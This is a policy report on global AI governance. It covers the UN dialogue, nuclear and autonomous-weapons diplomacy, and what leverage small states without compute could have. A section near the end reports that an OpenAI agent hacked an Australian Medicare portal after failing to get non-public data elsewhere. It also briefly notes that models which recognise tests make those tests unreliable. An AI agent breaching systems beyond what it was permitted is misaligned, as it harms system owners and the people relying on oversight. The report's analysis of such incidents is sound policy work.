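The clearest demands for limits came from outside government. The Global South Alliance, a non-governmental coalition, asked the Dialogue in a written submission, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), to agree on definitions of "AI red lines", meaning uses and practices that no one should accept because of their risks to human rights, democracy and society. Bąk and his co-authors wanted a standing group on frontier and catastrophic risks, with members from every region and a mandate to commission independent technical assessments. They complained that policymakers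 in Asia who were busy keeping up with foreign AI had hardly begun to discuss such risks.

In another submission, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), campaigners from the Global Digital Justice Forum asked governments to adopt a principle from climate law, "common but differentiated responsibilities", as a basic norm for AI. Under this principle, all states share a problem, but some owe more because of their past conduct or their means. It would suit states that have no frontier AI. But in the climate talks it supported a division that gave China lighter duties than industrialised countries, and China now has the second-largest share of AI computing power. Small states would need a version that divides countries by the AI they control, not by their income or their status in 1992.

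In the Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). According to the same article, dated 20 November, Guterres would co-host a summit on AI safety in Barbados the following Monday. Its stated aim was to close the gap between the growing risks and many countries' capacity to respond, which combined the two priorities that the July consultation had ranked separately.

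### Agreements among those who have the technology

On 29 September 2026, nearly three months after the Geneva meeting, the White House and six AI firms reached a voluntary accord. The United States and China announced an AI dialogue the same month, although Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests the two had been moving apart over the summer. Leading AI laboratories also made pledges on outside evaluators.

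These arrangements have far fewer participants than the UN's Dialogue, but they are not legally stronger.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies, researchers and campaigners | Discussion |
| White House accord | The American government and six AI firms | Voluntary undertakings |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Talks |
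| Pledges on outside evaluators | The laboratories that made them | The laboratories' own promises |

The difference is that the participants control the technology. Even a voluntary change in how six firms test their models would alter the risk for everyone. If more than 160 delegations agreed on the same change in Geneva, nothing would happen unless the firms or their home governments went along with it.

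That control matters for outside evaluation. One promising method is to train a second program to predict from a model's internal activity whether, for example, the model is being honest. The Panel notes that independent experts can use this method on a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access than they usually get. A laboratory could therefore pledge access that no small state can secure for itself. But the laboratory can withdraw its pledge, and the pledge gives other governments no right to the evaluators' findings.

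Talks between the United States and China need not harm other countries. Their joint statements on climate in 2014 and 2015 made a universal treaty more likely. But all governments were already negotiating that treaty under a deadline. They have no draft of a universal treaty on AI, so an understanding between the two powers could become the main agreement by default.

The United States and China also each lead a wider group. The American-led Pax Silica covers supply chains for chips and AI, and Britain has signed up to it. China promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Chatham House concludes that the UN process cannot compete with these groups or impose binding limits on either country, and that it will help countries outside the rivalry most.

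Days after the Dialogue, the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, launched a more selective body, the AI for Good Global Commission, with Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. Its 40 or so members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that none come from civil society or universities. Rwanda is a least developed country, so poorer states have a prominent voice on the commission. But the commission's task is to widen access and build trust, and it has no regulatory role.

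### A seat, and what a state can do with it

The best argument for the Dialogue is that it admits every country. According to a UN count that the Panel cites, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. Bąk and co-authors point out that only the UN gives every member an equal seat. AOSIS could not have pressed for 1.5°C if governments had settled the goal in the G7.

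Regular meetings also give states time to form coalitions and refine their demands. The islands' 2008 slogan took seven years to get into a treaty. More than 500 of the submissions made before the Geneva meeting asked for the process to continue. The General Assembly created the process by resolution, so a new secretary-general cannot abolish it alone, though Chatham House warns that one could neglect it.

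But the islands' seat at the COPs was valuable because they could refuse to agree, and the Geneva meeting had no decision to refuse. The co-chairs wrote their summary even though about 30 UN members sent no delegation. A small state could have protested or walked out, but it could not have denied the United States or China anything that either wanted from the meeting.

At an AI summit that same week, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, how the UN could offer the global South more than "a performative seat at the table". She replied that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible", Stokel-Walker reports. That is too gloomy as a general rule, since nearly all of those states adopted the Paris Agreement, though they had a deadline and had spent years working on a text.

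The lack of a negotiated text does have one advantage for small states. At COP31, Saudi Arabia and its allies kept fossil fuels out of the draft by threatening to object. No government can block a co-chairs' summary in that way, so López and Tammsaar could record a concern that the United States or China disliked. However, both countries can ignore the summary.

The Dialogue's next meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, may bring governments closer to a real negotiation. On 16 October 2026, the president of the Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as co-chairs. Under paragraph 8 of the resolution, they must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI internationally, as well as write a summary.

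The Assembly will draw on these understandings when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital policy, during the session that begins in September 2027. It may also decide then whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. States will therefore have wording to negotiate, and an ambassador from an AOSIS country will help run the talks.

A co-chair has to work for all governments, so Williams cannot simply promote her own country's demands. She and Cha can still influence which subjects governments discuss and whose proposals they hear early, an advantage that small island negotiators said they lacked in Antalya. If the consultations fail, however, AI developers will lose nothing, because they can keep training models while governments argue, just as the oil exporters could keep selling oil.

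## Weapons rules sought by states without the weapons

The UN's AI dialogue has so far produced no limits on what developers may build. States that lack a weapon have gone further and tried to restrict the countries that have it. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Even more states want rules on weapons that select their own targets, and they have kept negotiating in a forum where Russia or the United States can block an agreement.

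### A ban without the nuclear powers

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France promised to pursue disarmament, while the other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. Four decades later those five countries still had thousands of warheads, and many of the other members had lost patience.

These governments shifted their argument from military strategy to what a nuclear explosion does to people. At three conferences, in Oslo in 2013 and in Nayarit, Mexico, and Vienna in 2014, they discussed the effects on health, food and the climate, and whether any relief agency could cope. Every country could then claim to be an affected party, since fallout and failed harvests would reach states without warheads.

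The General Assembly then called a conference to negotiate a ban, and on 7 July 2017 the delegates adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by vote. The Netherlands, the only NATO member that took part, voted against it. Singapore, which belongs to AOSIS, abstained. According to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*, the treaty took effect on 22 January 2021 and bans its members from developing, testing, producing, possessing, transferring, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It also requires them to help victims and clean up contaminated land.

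ABC Color's *Los países del tratado antinuclear ofrecen diálogo a las potencias* (2026) reports that by December 2026 the nuclear ban treaty had 75 parties, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it. Many of the parties are small island states, including Fiji, Jamaica, Tuvalu and Vanuatu. Kiribati, also a party, has a direct grievance because Britain and the United States tested hydrogen bombs on its territory.

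The Marshall Islands has at least as strong a grievance. The United States exploded 67 nuclear devices there between 1946 and 1958. Its delegates voted for the treaty in 2017, but for years afterwards the government did not sign it. The country relies on the United States for its defence, so it had far less freedom on this subject than in the climate talks.

A treaty binds only the states that join it. On the day of the vote on the nuclear ban treaty, the United States, Britain and France declared that they never intended to join it. All nine countries that have nuclear weapons, or are believed to have them, boycotted the treaty's first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026, according to the Associated Press report *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, published by WPXI.

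### Effects on countries outside the treaty

Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty never expected the nuclear powers to sign at once. They hoped the treaty would make the weapons shameful, so that voters, banks and allies would press the governments that keep them. At the review conference, the parties promised to stigmatise possession by any state and to challenge what they called the fallacy of nuclear deterrence. Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African ambassador who presided, told reporters that the treaty's norms were already affecting nuclear-armed states.

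Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, gave two examples. Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans a week earlier, and during the conference France expanded its law on compensation for victims of its tests. Parke said both governments knew the conference would take up this issue.

There is little evidence beyond the timing that the treaty led to either measure. France first passed a compensation law in 2010, seven years before the treaty existed, and British veterans had campaigned for decades. Both measures also deal with past nuclear tests, and neither government gave up any warheads.

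Divestment is another possible effect. In January 2018, six months after the vote, the large Dutch pension fund ABP announced that it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons. The treaty may have influenced the fund, though ABP decided to drop tobacco companies at the same time. The governments that buy nuclear weapons kept buying them regardless. Beatrice Fihn, Parke's predecessor, complained in 2022 that the nuclear-armed states had spent over $82 billion maintaining and upgrading their arsenals (Gwinnett Daily Post, *Russia blocks final draft of nuclear disarmament treaty at UN*).

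The treaty has not visibly reduced the danger. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the president of the General Assembly told the treaty's review conference that the total is likely to rise, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without a binding limit for the first time since 1972. The treaty has not stopped those arsenals from growing, though nobody can say whether they would be growing faster without it.

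The parties have achieved more among themselves. They agreed that the UN would run a programme to match communities harmed by the more than 2,000 nuclear tests with governments and charities willing to help. They postponed creating a trust fund to help victims and clean up test sites. Like the loss and damage fund, the programme will depend on voluntary offers, and the countries that carried out the tests were not at the meeting to offer help.

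### The talks that include the nuclear powers

The NPT has 191 parties, including five of the nine nuclear-armed states, and its members review it every few years by consensus. The last three reviews, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, failed. Russia blocked the final draft in 2022.

In May 2026 negotiators at the UN nuclear nonproliferation talks spent four weeks trying to avoid another failure. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), they cut from the draft an expression of concern about North Korea's nuclear programme, a reference to Iran's failure to comply and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. Even then, the president of the talks, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that the parties could not agree and did not put the document forward.

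Six months later he spoke for Vietnam at the review of the ban treaty, where the delegates did adopt a declaration, which called an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrine "imperative". That sentence would have had no chance in May, but it was easier to agree on in December because none of the governments that would have to change their doctrine were present.

### Weapons that select their own targets

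Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that a remotely piloted drone is usually not autonomous, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI. AI can make an autonomous weapon harder to predict, which makes it harder for a commander to spare civilians as the laws of war require.

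Autonomous weapons are the clearest case so far in which states without leading AI industries have pressed for binding limits on a use of AI. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could obtain autonomous weapons that target people. That would worry a country such as Haiti, whose government already struggles against armed gangs.

In February 2023, Latin American and Caribbean governments meeting in Costa Rica called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The Caribbean Community, nearly all of whose members also belong to AOSIS, declared its support for binding rules that September. West African governments did the same in Freetown in April 2024. These declarations created no obligations, but they gave small delegations an agreed position to take to the UN.

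Formal talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. Its 128 parties, which include the major military powers, decide by consensus. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

The talks on autonomous weapons have produced some principles but no rules. In 2019 the parties agreed that existing international law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. At the review conference of December 2021, Russia, the United States and others resisted binding rules, and the parties sent the subject back to a group of government experts. The American delegation argued that a non-binding text could clarify the law and encourage responsible conduct. Campaigners called the talks a dead end and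 suggested that willing states agree on rules first and then press the others, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

### The votes in New York

Supporters also turned to the General Assembly, where 70 states made a joint statement on autonomous weapons in 2022, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. In October 2023, António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, Computer Weekly reports. Weeks later, the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved its first resolution on the subject and has approved another each year since.

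| First Committee vote | What the resolution asked for | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Governments' views and a report by the secretary-general | 164 |
| November 2024 | Talks in New York open to every state | 161 |
| November 2025 | Completion in Geneva of the elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations | 156 |
| October 2026 | Negotiation of an instrument | 163 |

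From 2023 to 2025, no more than five states voted against any of the three resolutions in committee. Support hardly changed as states went from demanding a report to demanding negotiations. The first count comes from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Stop Killer Robots published the others in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

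The full Assembly votes again on whatever the committee sends it. It adopted the first resolution in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and the second in December 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. But Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) notes that the second resolution did not order treaty negotiations, because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed this. The sponsors could have won a vote on a stronger text, but they may have judged that negotiations without the United States would be worth less than continued talks with it.

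Four of the largest military powers have taken different positions:

- Russia voted against the 2023 resolution and said it would undermine the expert group in Geneva.
- The United States voted for that resolution but has consistently opposed a binding treaty.
- India joined Russia in voting against the resolution and has long argued that a treaty would be premature.
- China abstained. It has said it would accept a ban on autonomous weapons that nobody can stop once they have been launched, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would probably cover few weapons that armies want.

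The Assembly has also voted on wider military uses of AI. In December 2025 it adopted a resolution on AI and international security by 167 votes to 5, and a more specific one demanding human control over nuclear command systems by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States and Russia among the opponents of both. Britain and France also opposed the second, which concerned weapons that only nine countries have.

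### What the November 2026 conference decided

On 5 September 2026, just before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, the expert group in Geneva agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons and sets out elements of possible rules, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text left open whether the rules would be binding. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it.

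Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations on a treaty. None of the seven is a small island developing state or a least developed country. They had larger diplomatic services than most island states, but none develops frontier AI on the scale of the United States or China.

When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Its procedural objections led to several formal meetings being cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and the final bargaining lasted until after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed.

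Much of the argument was over the word "negotiate". Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said that some delegations would not accept it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that "elaborate" replaced it. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding.

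Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Nakamitsu has a point, since earlier mandates were mainly for discussion and this one is for drafting. But Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, and governments have not yet agreed to start negotiating one.

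The ICRC also reminded governments of the 163 votes in New York a month earlier. That majority had no formal weight in Geneva. The CCW has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of those 163 states do not belong to it, and many small island states are outside it. The number also overstates support for a treaty, since a government can vote to negotiate an "instrument" and later insist that it be voluntary.

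### Taking part and blocking

When states that possess a weapon help write the rules on it, they can weaken or block those rules by withholding their consent. Other states can write stronger rules without them, but those rules do not bind the states whose conduct they are meant to change.

| Forum | Who with the weapons takes part | How it decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT reviews | Five of the nine nuclear-armed states | Consensus | No agreed outcome in 2015, 2022 or 2026 |
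| Nuclear ban treaty | None | Adopted by vote in 2017 | A complete ban, binding on 75 states without the weapons |
| CCW | The major military powers | Consensus | Two more years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons |
| General Assembly | All UN members | Vote | Resolutions that no state has to obey |

The military powers take part in the UN General Assembly and cannot block a vote there, but its resolutions do not bind them. The Security Council can bind every member state, but its five permanent members all have nuclear weapons, and any of them can veto a resolution.

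A majority can vote to adopt a new treaty on autonomous weapons, but governments that oppose it can still decline to join. The International Maritime Organization is partly different because its members already belong to a treaty they can amend by vote. There is no comparable treaty on autonomous weapons that a majority could amend.

States can ban a weapon even under a consensus rule. In 1995 the CCW's parties banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. Military powers could accept that ban because they expected to lose little by it. They expect autonomous weapons to be much more useful, and companies and armies are already developing them.

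Going ahead without the main powers has also worked in one case. Stern cites the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which influenced many states even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Mines are cheap, and most armies could manage without them. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced they would leave the treaty because they feared Russia. A norm that depends on shame is weakest when governments feel threatened, and nuclear-armed states say this is when they need their weapons.

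The two routes can also support each other. Russia objected in 2023 that the Assembly was undermining the talks in Geneva, which suggests it would rather keep the subject in a forum where it has a veto. That preference may help explain why it accepted the November mandate, which it could have blocked. If so, the votes in New York had some effect in Geneva because they made it believable that supporters would take the negotiations elsewhere.

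If the Geneva talks fail again in 2028, the supporters could write their own treaty forbidding weapons that target people, as the ICRC wants. That threat is limited, though, because Russia and the United States could keep building these weapons, as the nuclear powers have kept their warheads.

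## Could states without compute win comparable leverage over frontier AI?

A treaty on frontier AI that left out the United States and China would be as limited as an autonomous weapons ban without the main military powers. To change what developers do, states without compute have to influence the firms and governments that have it, as the islands occasionally influenced large emitters.

### Who lacks compute and who is highly affected

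In the most recent widely cited count of AI compute, from mid-2025, University of Oxford researchers found data centres with AI chips in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Twenty-four had chips suited to training models, and nine had only chips for running finished ones. Brazil was the only South American country that hosted such compute in the public cloud, and South Africa was the only African one. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* puts the total at 32 and adds that more than 150 countries have virtually no access to the compute needed for training.

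Such counts make the technology look more widely shared than it is. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, whose method Oxford researchers also helped to develop, records which types of chip cloud companies offer in each place but not how many, so a country with one modest facility looks much like a country with hundreds.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than one Amazon-Anthropic cluster in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major known concentration of AI chips in operation.

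Nearly every state, including some rich ones, therefore lacks large-scale compute, but some are more exposed than others to what developers do. Dependence is a better test than lack of compute for identifying the states most affected. A state is highly affected if a failure of frontier AI could disrupt much of its economy or public services and it cannot inspect, replace or shut down the system responsible.

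The Maldives comes close to meeting this test. Its people live across a chain of 1,190 islands, and the government cannot staff an office on each, so it has to provide services online. Mohamed Shareef, a former Maldivian technology minister, explains in *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels* that a small state seeking a national digital identity system may find only two credible suppliers. Data protection authorities in such states have between one and five technical staff.

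No UN body keeps a list of states that are highly affected in this sense, and such a list would change whenever a government signed or ended a contract.

### The islands' advantages compared

| What helped the islands | How it worked on climate | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful states wanted a decision and could hardly adopt it over a large group's objection | The Paris Agreement needed consensus | Lacking: no major power needs a UN decision on AI |
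| A single measurable demand with official science behind it | 1.5°C, which UN reviews examined | Partly present: the UN has a scientific panel but no agreed scale of dangerous capabilities |
| Geography fixed who the victims were | Low-lying states could not stop being low-lying | Lacking: the victims differ from one harm to the next |
| Some powerful states were allies | The EU and, in Paris, the United States and Brazil | Partly present: some middle powers want binding rules but do not lead in the technology |
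| The campaigns had time | Seven years for 1.5°C and 31 for the fund | Lacking: models improve within months |
| Agreement cost the powerful little at signature | No fixed emission cuts and no compulsory payments | Present for reporting rules, lacking for limits on models |

The greatest handicap for states without compute is probably that they have no comparable decision to block. AOSIS could have denied the United States, China and the EU a climate treaty that all three wanted, but none of them needs the UN's approval to develop AI. The closest equivalent is the set of "common understandings" that governments are supposed to reach in New York in May 2027, and the United States and China would lose little if those talks failed.

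That could change if developers came to prefer one set of international rules to dozens of national ones. Their home governments might then want an agreement that covers every country, and other states could ask for something in return for their consent.

A measurable demand is easier to imagine. The EU's AI law presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Developers can work out a model's total before training starts. But the total measures only the computation used in training, and as methods improve, a smaller training run can produce an equally dangerous model.

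A capability threshold would apply to what a model can do, which is closer to what people fear. But it would depend on tests, which are unreliable if models can recognise them. By contrast, the governments that argued over the 1.5°C limit agreed on how to measure temperature.

The islands were also short of time because the sea kept rising while they negotiated, but AI developers are moving much faster. Seven years passed between the islands' slogan and the Paris Agreement. At the pace of progress that the UN's scientific panel cites, the software tasks that leading AI systems can complete would become at least 4,000 times as long in that time. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but a limit based on today's models could be obsolete before governments finish drafting it.

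Large emitters could accept 1.5°C in 2015 without naming any cut they would make. Governments could agree just as easily on common risk categories or a register of AI incidents. A ban on training models above some level would be harder to agree on, because a few firms would have to stop expensive projects at once and each would fear that a rival abroad had carried on. The shipping levy, which its opponents had strong reasons to fight, is the closer precedent for such a ban.

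### A harm that everyone shares

Sceptics can argue that AI's gravest harms would produce no equivalent of AOSIS. If developers lost control of a powerful model, or someone used one to make a biological weapon, people in Washington and Beijing would be in danger along with people in Malé. Small states would therefore have no special claim to speak for the victims.

The same fact makes a wider coalition possible. Supporters of the nuclear ban built their majority partly on the argument that a nuclear war would harm every country. A campaign to limit AI could also find allies among voters in the countries that develop it. Data centres and AI regulation were prominent issues in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, took this as evidence that AI companies need a "social licence", meaning public acceptance. The islands had less help of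 this kind because few American voters expected rising seas to submerge their whole country.

A wide coalition may not be a committed one, though. For most members, AI would be one worry among many, and a government could drop the issue if a company offered it a data centre. The Marshall Islands had no such option on climate. The United States could also present itself as an affected party by saying that it was already protecting its own people from the same danger. That would weaken the leverage that states without compute get from being affected.

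### Asking for access and limits together

In the UN's consultation, governments ranked capacity-building first, and Caribbean leaders have asked mainly for a share in the technology. Low internet access helps to explain this, because governments whose people are mostly offline have more urgent tasks than limiting AI models built in California. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports that only 27% of people in low-income countries and 37% in Africa use the internet, against a world average of 67%.

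States without compute could ask for access to frontier AI and safeguards on its use in one bargain. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that gave up nuclear weapons were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes a similar bargain for AI, in which developers would let people everywhere download model weights, while safeguards built into the hardware would check how people used them.

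The weakness of this plan is that the checks would take place wherever the chips are. States without data centres would gain access to the models but would have to trust the United States, China and a few others to police their use.

Taxes offer another possible bargain. *Position* (2026) argues for taxes based on how much AI people use. It warns that without them, the countries that host the chips and AI companies will set the tax rates and keep most of the benefit. If governments could collect such a tax where customers live, a state without compute would receive some revenue.

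The revenue would also give that state a reason to want more AI use, which fits badly with a demand for limits. Pacific states had similarly mixed interests over the shipping levy.

### What developers need from other countries

A few firms and two governments make most of the decisions about frontier AI. Vili Lehdonvirta, an Oxford researcher, told NZ Herald that countries with compute might gain the kind of influence oil producers have had. But oil producers depend on their customers, and AI developers also depend on other countries, chiefly for markets, sites, energy, minerals and legal permission to operate.

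Markets give large countries the most leverage. Shareef writes that a small state's government contract is "a rounding error to a global supplier", and he recommends that small states bargain together through the Caribbean Community, the Pacific Islands Forum and the Indian Ocean Commission.

Pooling their efforts would help small states more with expertise than with price and terms. Even all the members of AOSIS together would be a small market, so a supplier could refuse their joint demands without losing much. But one regional team could examine systems for a dozen governments that could not each afford the staff.

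Governments can also set conditions in contracts before they have passed any law. Officials in Trinidad and Tobago reached this conclusion in a UN programme, according to UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026). Shareef has drafted five requirements that small states could use:

- Systems that decide who is eligible for a service must keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed.
- Citizens must be able to appeal to a person who has the authority to overturn an automated decision.
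- Suppliers must give notice of model changes that affect who qualifies.
- Citizens' data must stay in the country, and a third party must hold a copy of the model's components in case the supplier fails.
- Suppliers must disclose their sources of training data, their subcontractors and the legal jurisdictions involved.

These terms would protect citizens of the Maldives from a bad benefits system, but they would not affect training, because a company could meet them all and still build whatever it liked in its own country.

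Sites and energy are more directly tied to training. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, examines the idea that a state can govern AI through the data centres on its territory. The Carnegie Endowment points out that developers may need more foreign sites because limited grid capacity, permits and political opposition are slowing construction in the United States. Gulf states are already offering developers energy and capital.

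Companies are least likely to offer data centres to the states that have the least compute. North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region account for over 90% of the leading firms' projected AI compute, according to *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026). Many small islands generate electricity from imported diesel, which makes power expensive. A government that does attract a data centre has to compete with others that may apply less scrutiny.

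A host country would also still depend on American suppliers. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the American think tank CNAS, argues that a national data centre only moves a country's dependence to a different layer of American technology. If a host threatened to cut off the power, Washington could respond by threatening to cut off its supply of chips.

A few poor states have minerals they could withhold. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of the least developed countries, mines most of the world's cobalt. But China refines most of it, and a Congolese embargo would hurt battery makers long before it hurt AI developers. Low-lying atolls have few minerals on land.

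### Technological swing states

Some middle powers have far more to bargain with. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) calls them "technological swing states", meaning states that have substantial technical capacity and work with both the United States and China but cannot impose rules on everyone.

Tran's argument starts from the fact that even developers only partly understand how their models produce an answer. A developer's explanation therefore cannot settle whether a model is safe, so governments turn to audits, certificates and disclosure rules. The United States and China cannot reliably check each other's claims about AI, so a capable state that both trust could gain influence over the rules by designing or running the checks.

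Tran gives three examples:

- South Korea delays taking sides. It was expected to produce over 60% of the world's memory chips in 2025, and more than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024. It obtained waivers from American export controls for its companies' factories in China.
- Singapore works with each side on particular tasks. Its undersea cables and data centres serve much of Southeast Asia, and companies have adopted its 2019 framework for governing AI as a template.
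- India tries to change what governments discuss. When it chaired the G20 in 2023, it moved the debate on AI from security towards development.

South Korea is the clearest case of a state having influence over AI without hosting much compute. But it used that influence to protect its own chipmakers, and by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might withdraw the waivers. None of the examples shows a swing state getting a developer to limit a frontier model. Tran acknowledges that the study covers only three selected countries and does not offer a full causal theory.

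The requirement for technical capacity also rules out almost every small island and least developed state. Singapore, an AOSIS member, is an exception. If it certified AI models, other members could rely on its work without building their own institutions. But they could not assume that it would take their side. In the shipping talks, Singapore proposed the adjournment that stopped the Net-Zero Framework.

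### The Australian inquiry

Australia has gone further than most countries without large compute in using its jurisdiction over harm. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards it puts on public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent hacked the portal after failing to get non-public data from another health agency.

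OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It wrote to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes these dates from documents the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI reported finding no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

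In October an Australian parliamentary committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who had travelled from the United States. He said the company should have told those affected much sooner, and agreed that Services Australia might not have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things users had not intended. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome mandatory reporting, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

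The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that on 10 November, two months after OpenAI's email, Albanese promised an AI safety regulator and "mandatory" safeguards for companies operating in Australia. Frontier developers would have to let independent experts evaluate their models, report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and keep their systems secure throughout development. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review by its agencies, including one to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm.

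The Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* confirms that the government announced national AI laws on 15 July. OpenAI had not yet told the government about the breach, so the breach did not start this policy. It did give ministers a stronger case and a specific failure to correct, which probably explains why incident reporting is prominent in the November plan.

Australia also had sources of influence other than the harm from the breach, because it could withhold customers, land and a change in the law. OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre near Sydney, and both companies want changes to Australian copyright law that would make it easier to train models there. Australia's cyber security agencies want developers to train models locally because this would give the government "access and influence".

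So far Australia has obtained an apology, testimony and promises. The Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The bill is due in parliament in 2027. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not published a draft of the bill, a start date or the thresholds for which models it would cover.

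### A microstate with the same complaint

Tuvalu could pass the same law as Australia, because international law generally allows any state, large or small, to punish an act committed abroad that takes effect on its own territory. The difficulties would be detecting a breach and holding a foreign company to account.

Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it, and government staff took a day and a half to notice the email. A government with three technical staff would be less likely to detect an intrusion itself, and might struggle to confirm one after a warning.

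Kwon had good commercial reasons to appear before a committee in Sydney, but his company, OpenAI, would have much less reason to send anyone to Funafuti, Tuvalu's capital. If a Tuvaluan court fined OpenAI, it would probably find no local assets to seize, and American courts do not normally enforce foreign criminal fines. The company could also stop offering its services in Tuvalu at almost no cost to itself, and residents would lose a useful product.

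Small states could still gain some leverage through Australia. Australia and New Zealand belong to the Pacific Islands Forum, as do most of the Pacific's island states, so the Forum's members could agree to make developers report incidents anywhere in the region to a single contact point. A company that ignored the rule would then have to answer to Australia as well as Tuvalu. Island governments could also accept the results of Australia's model evaluations instead of trying to repeat them.

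But Australia would have to agree, and a future Australian government could drop the arrangement to improve relations with Washington. The islands would be relying on a larger ally, as they did in Paris.

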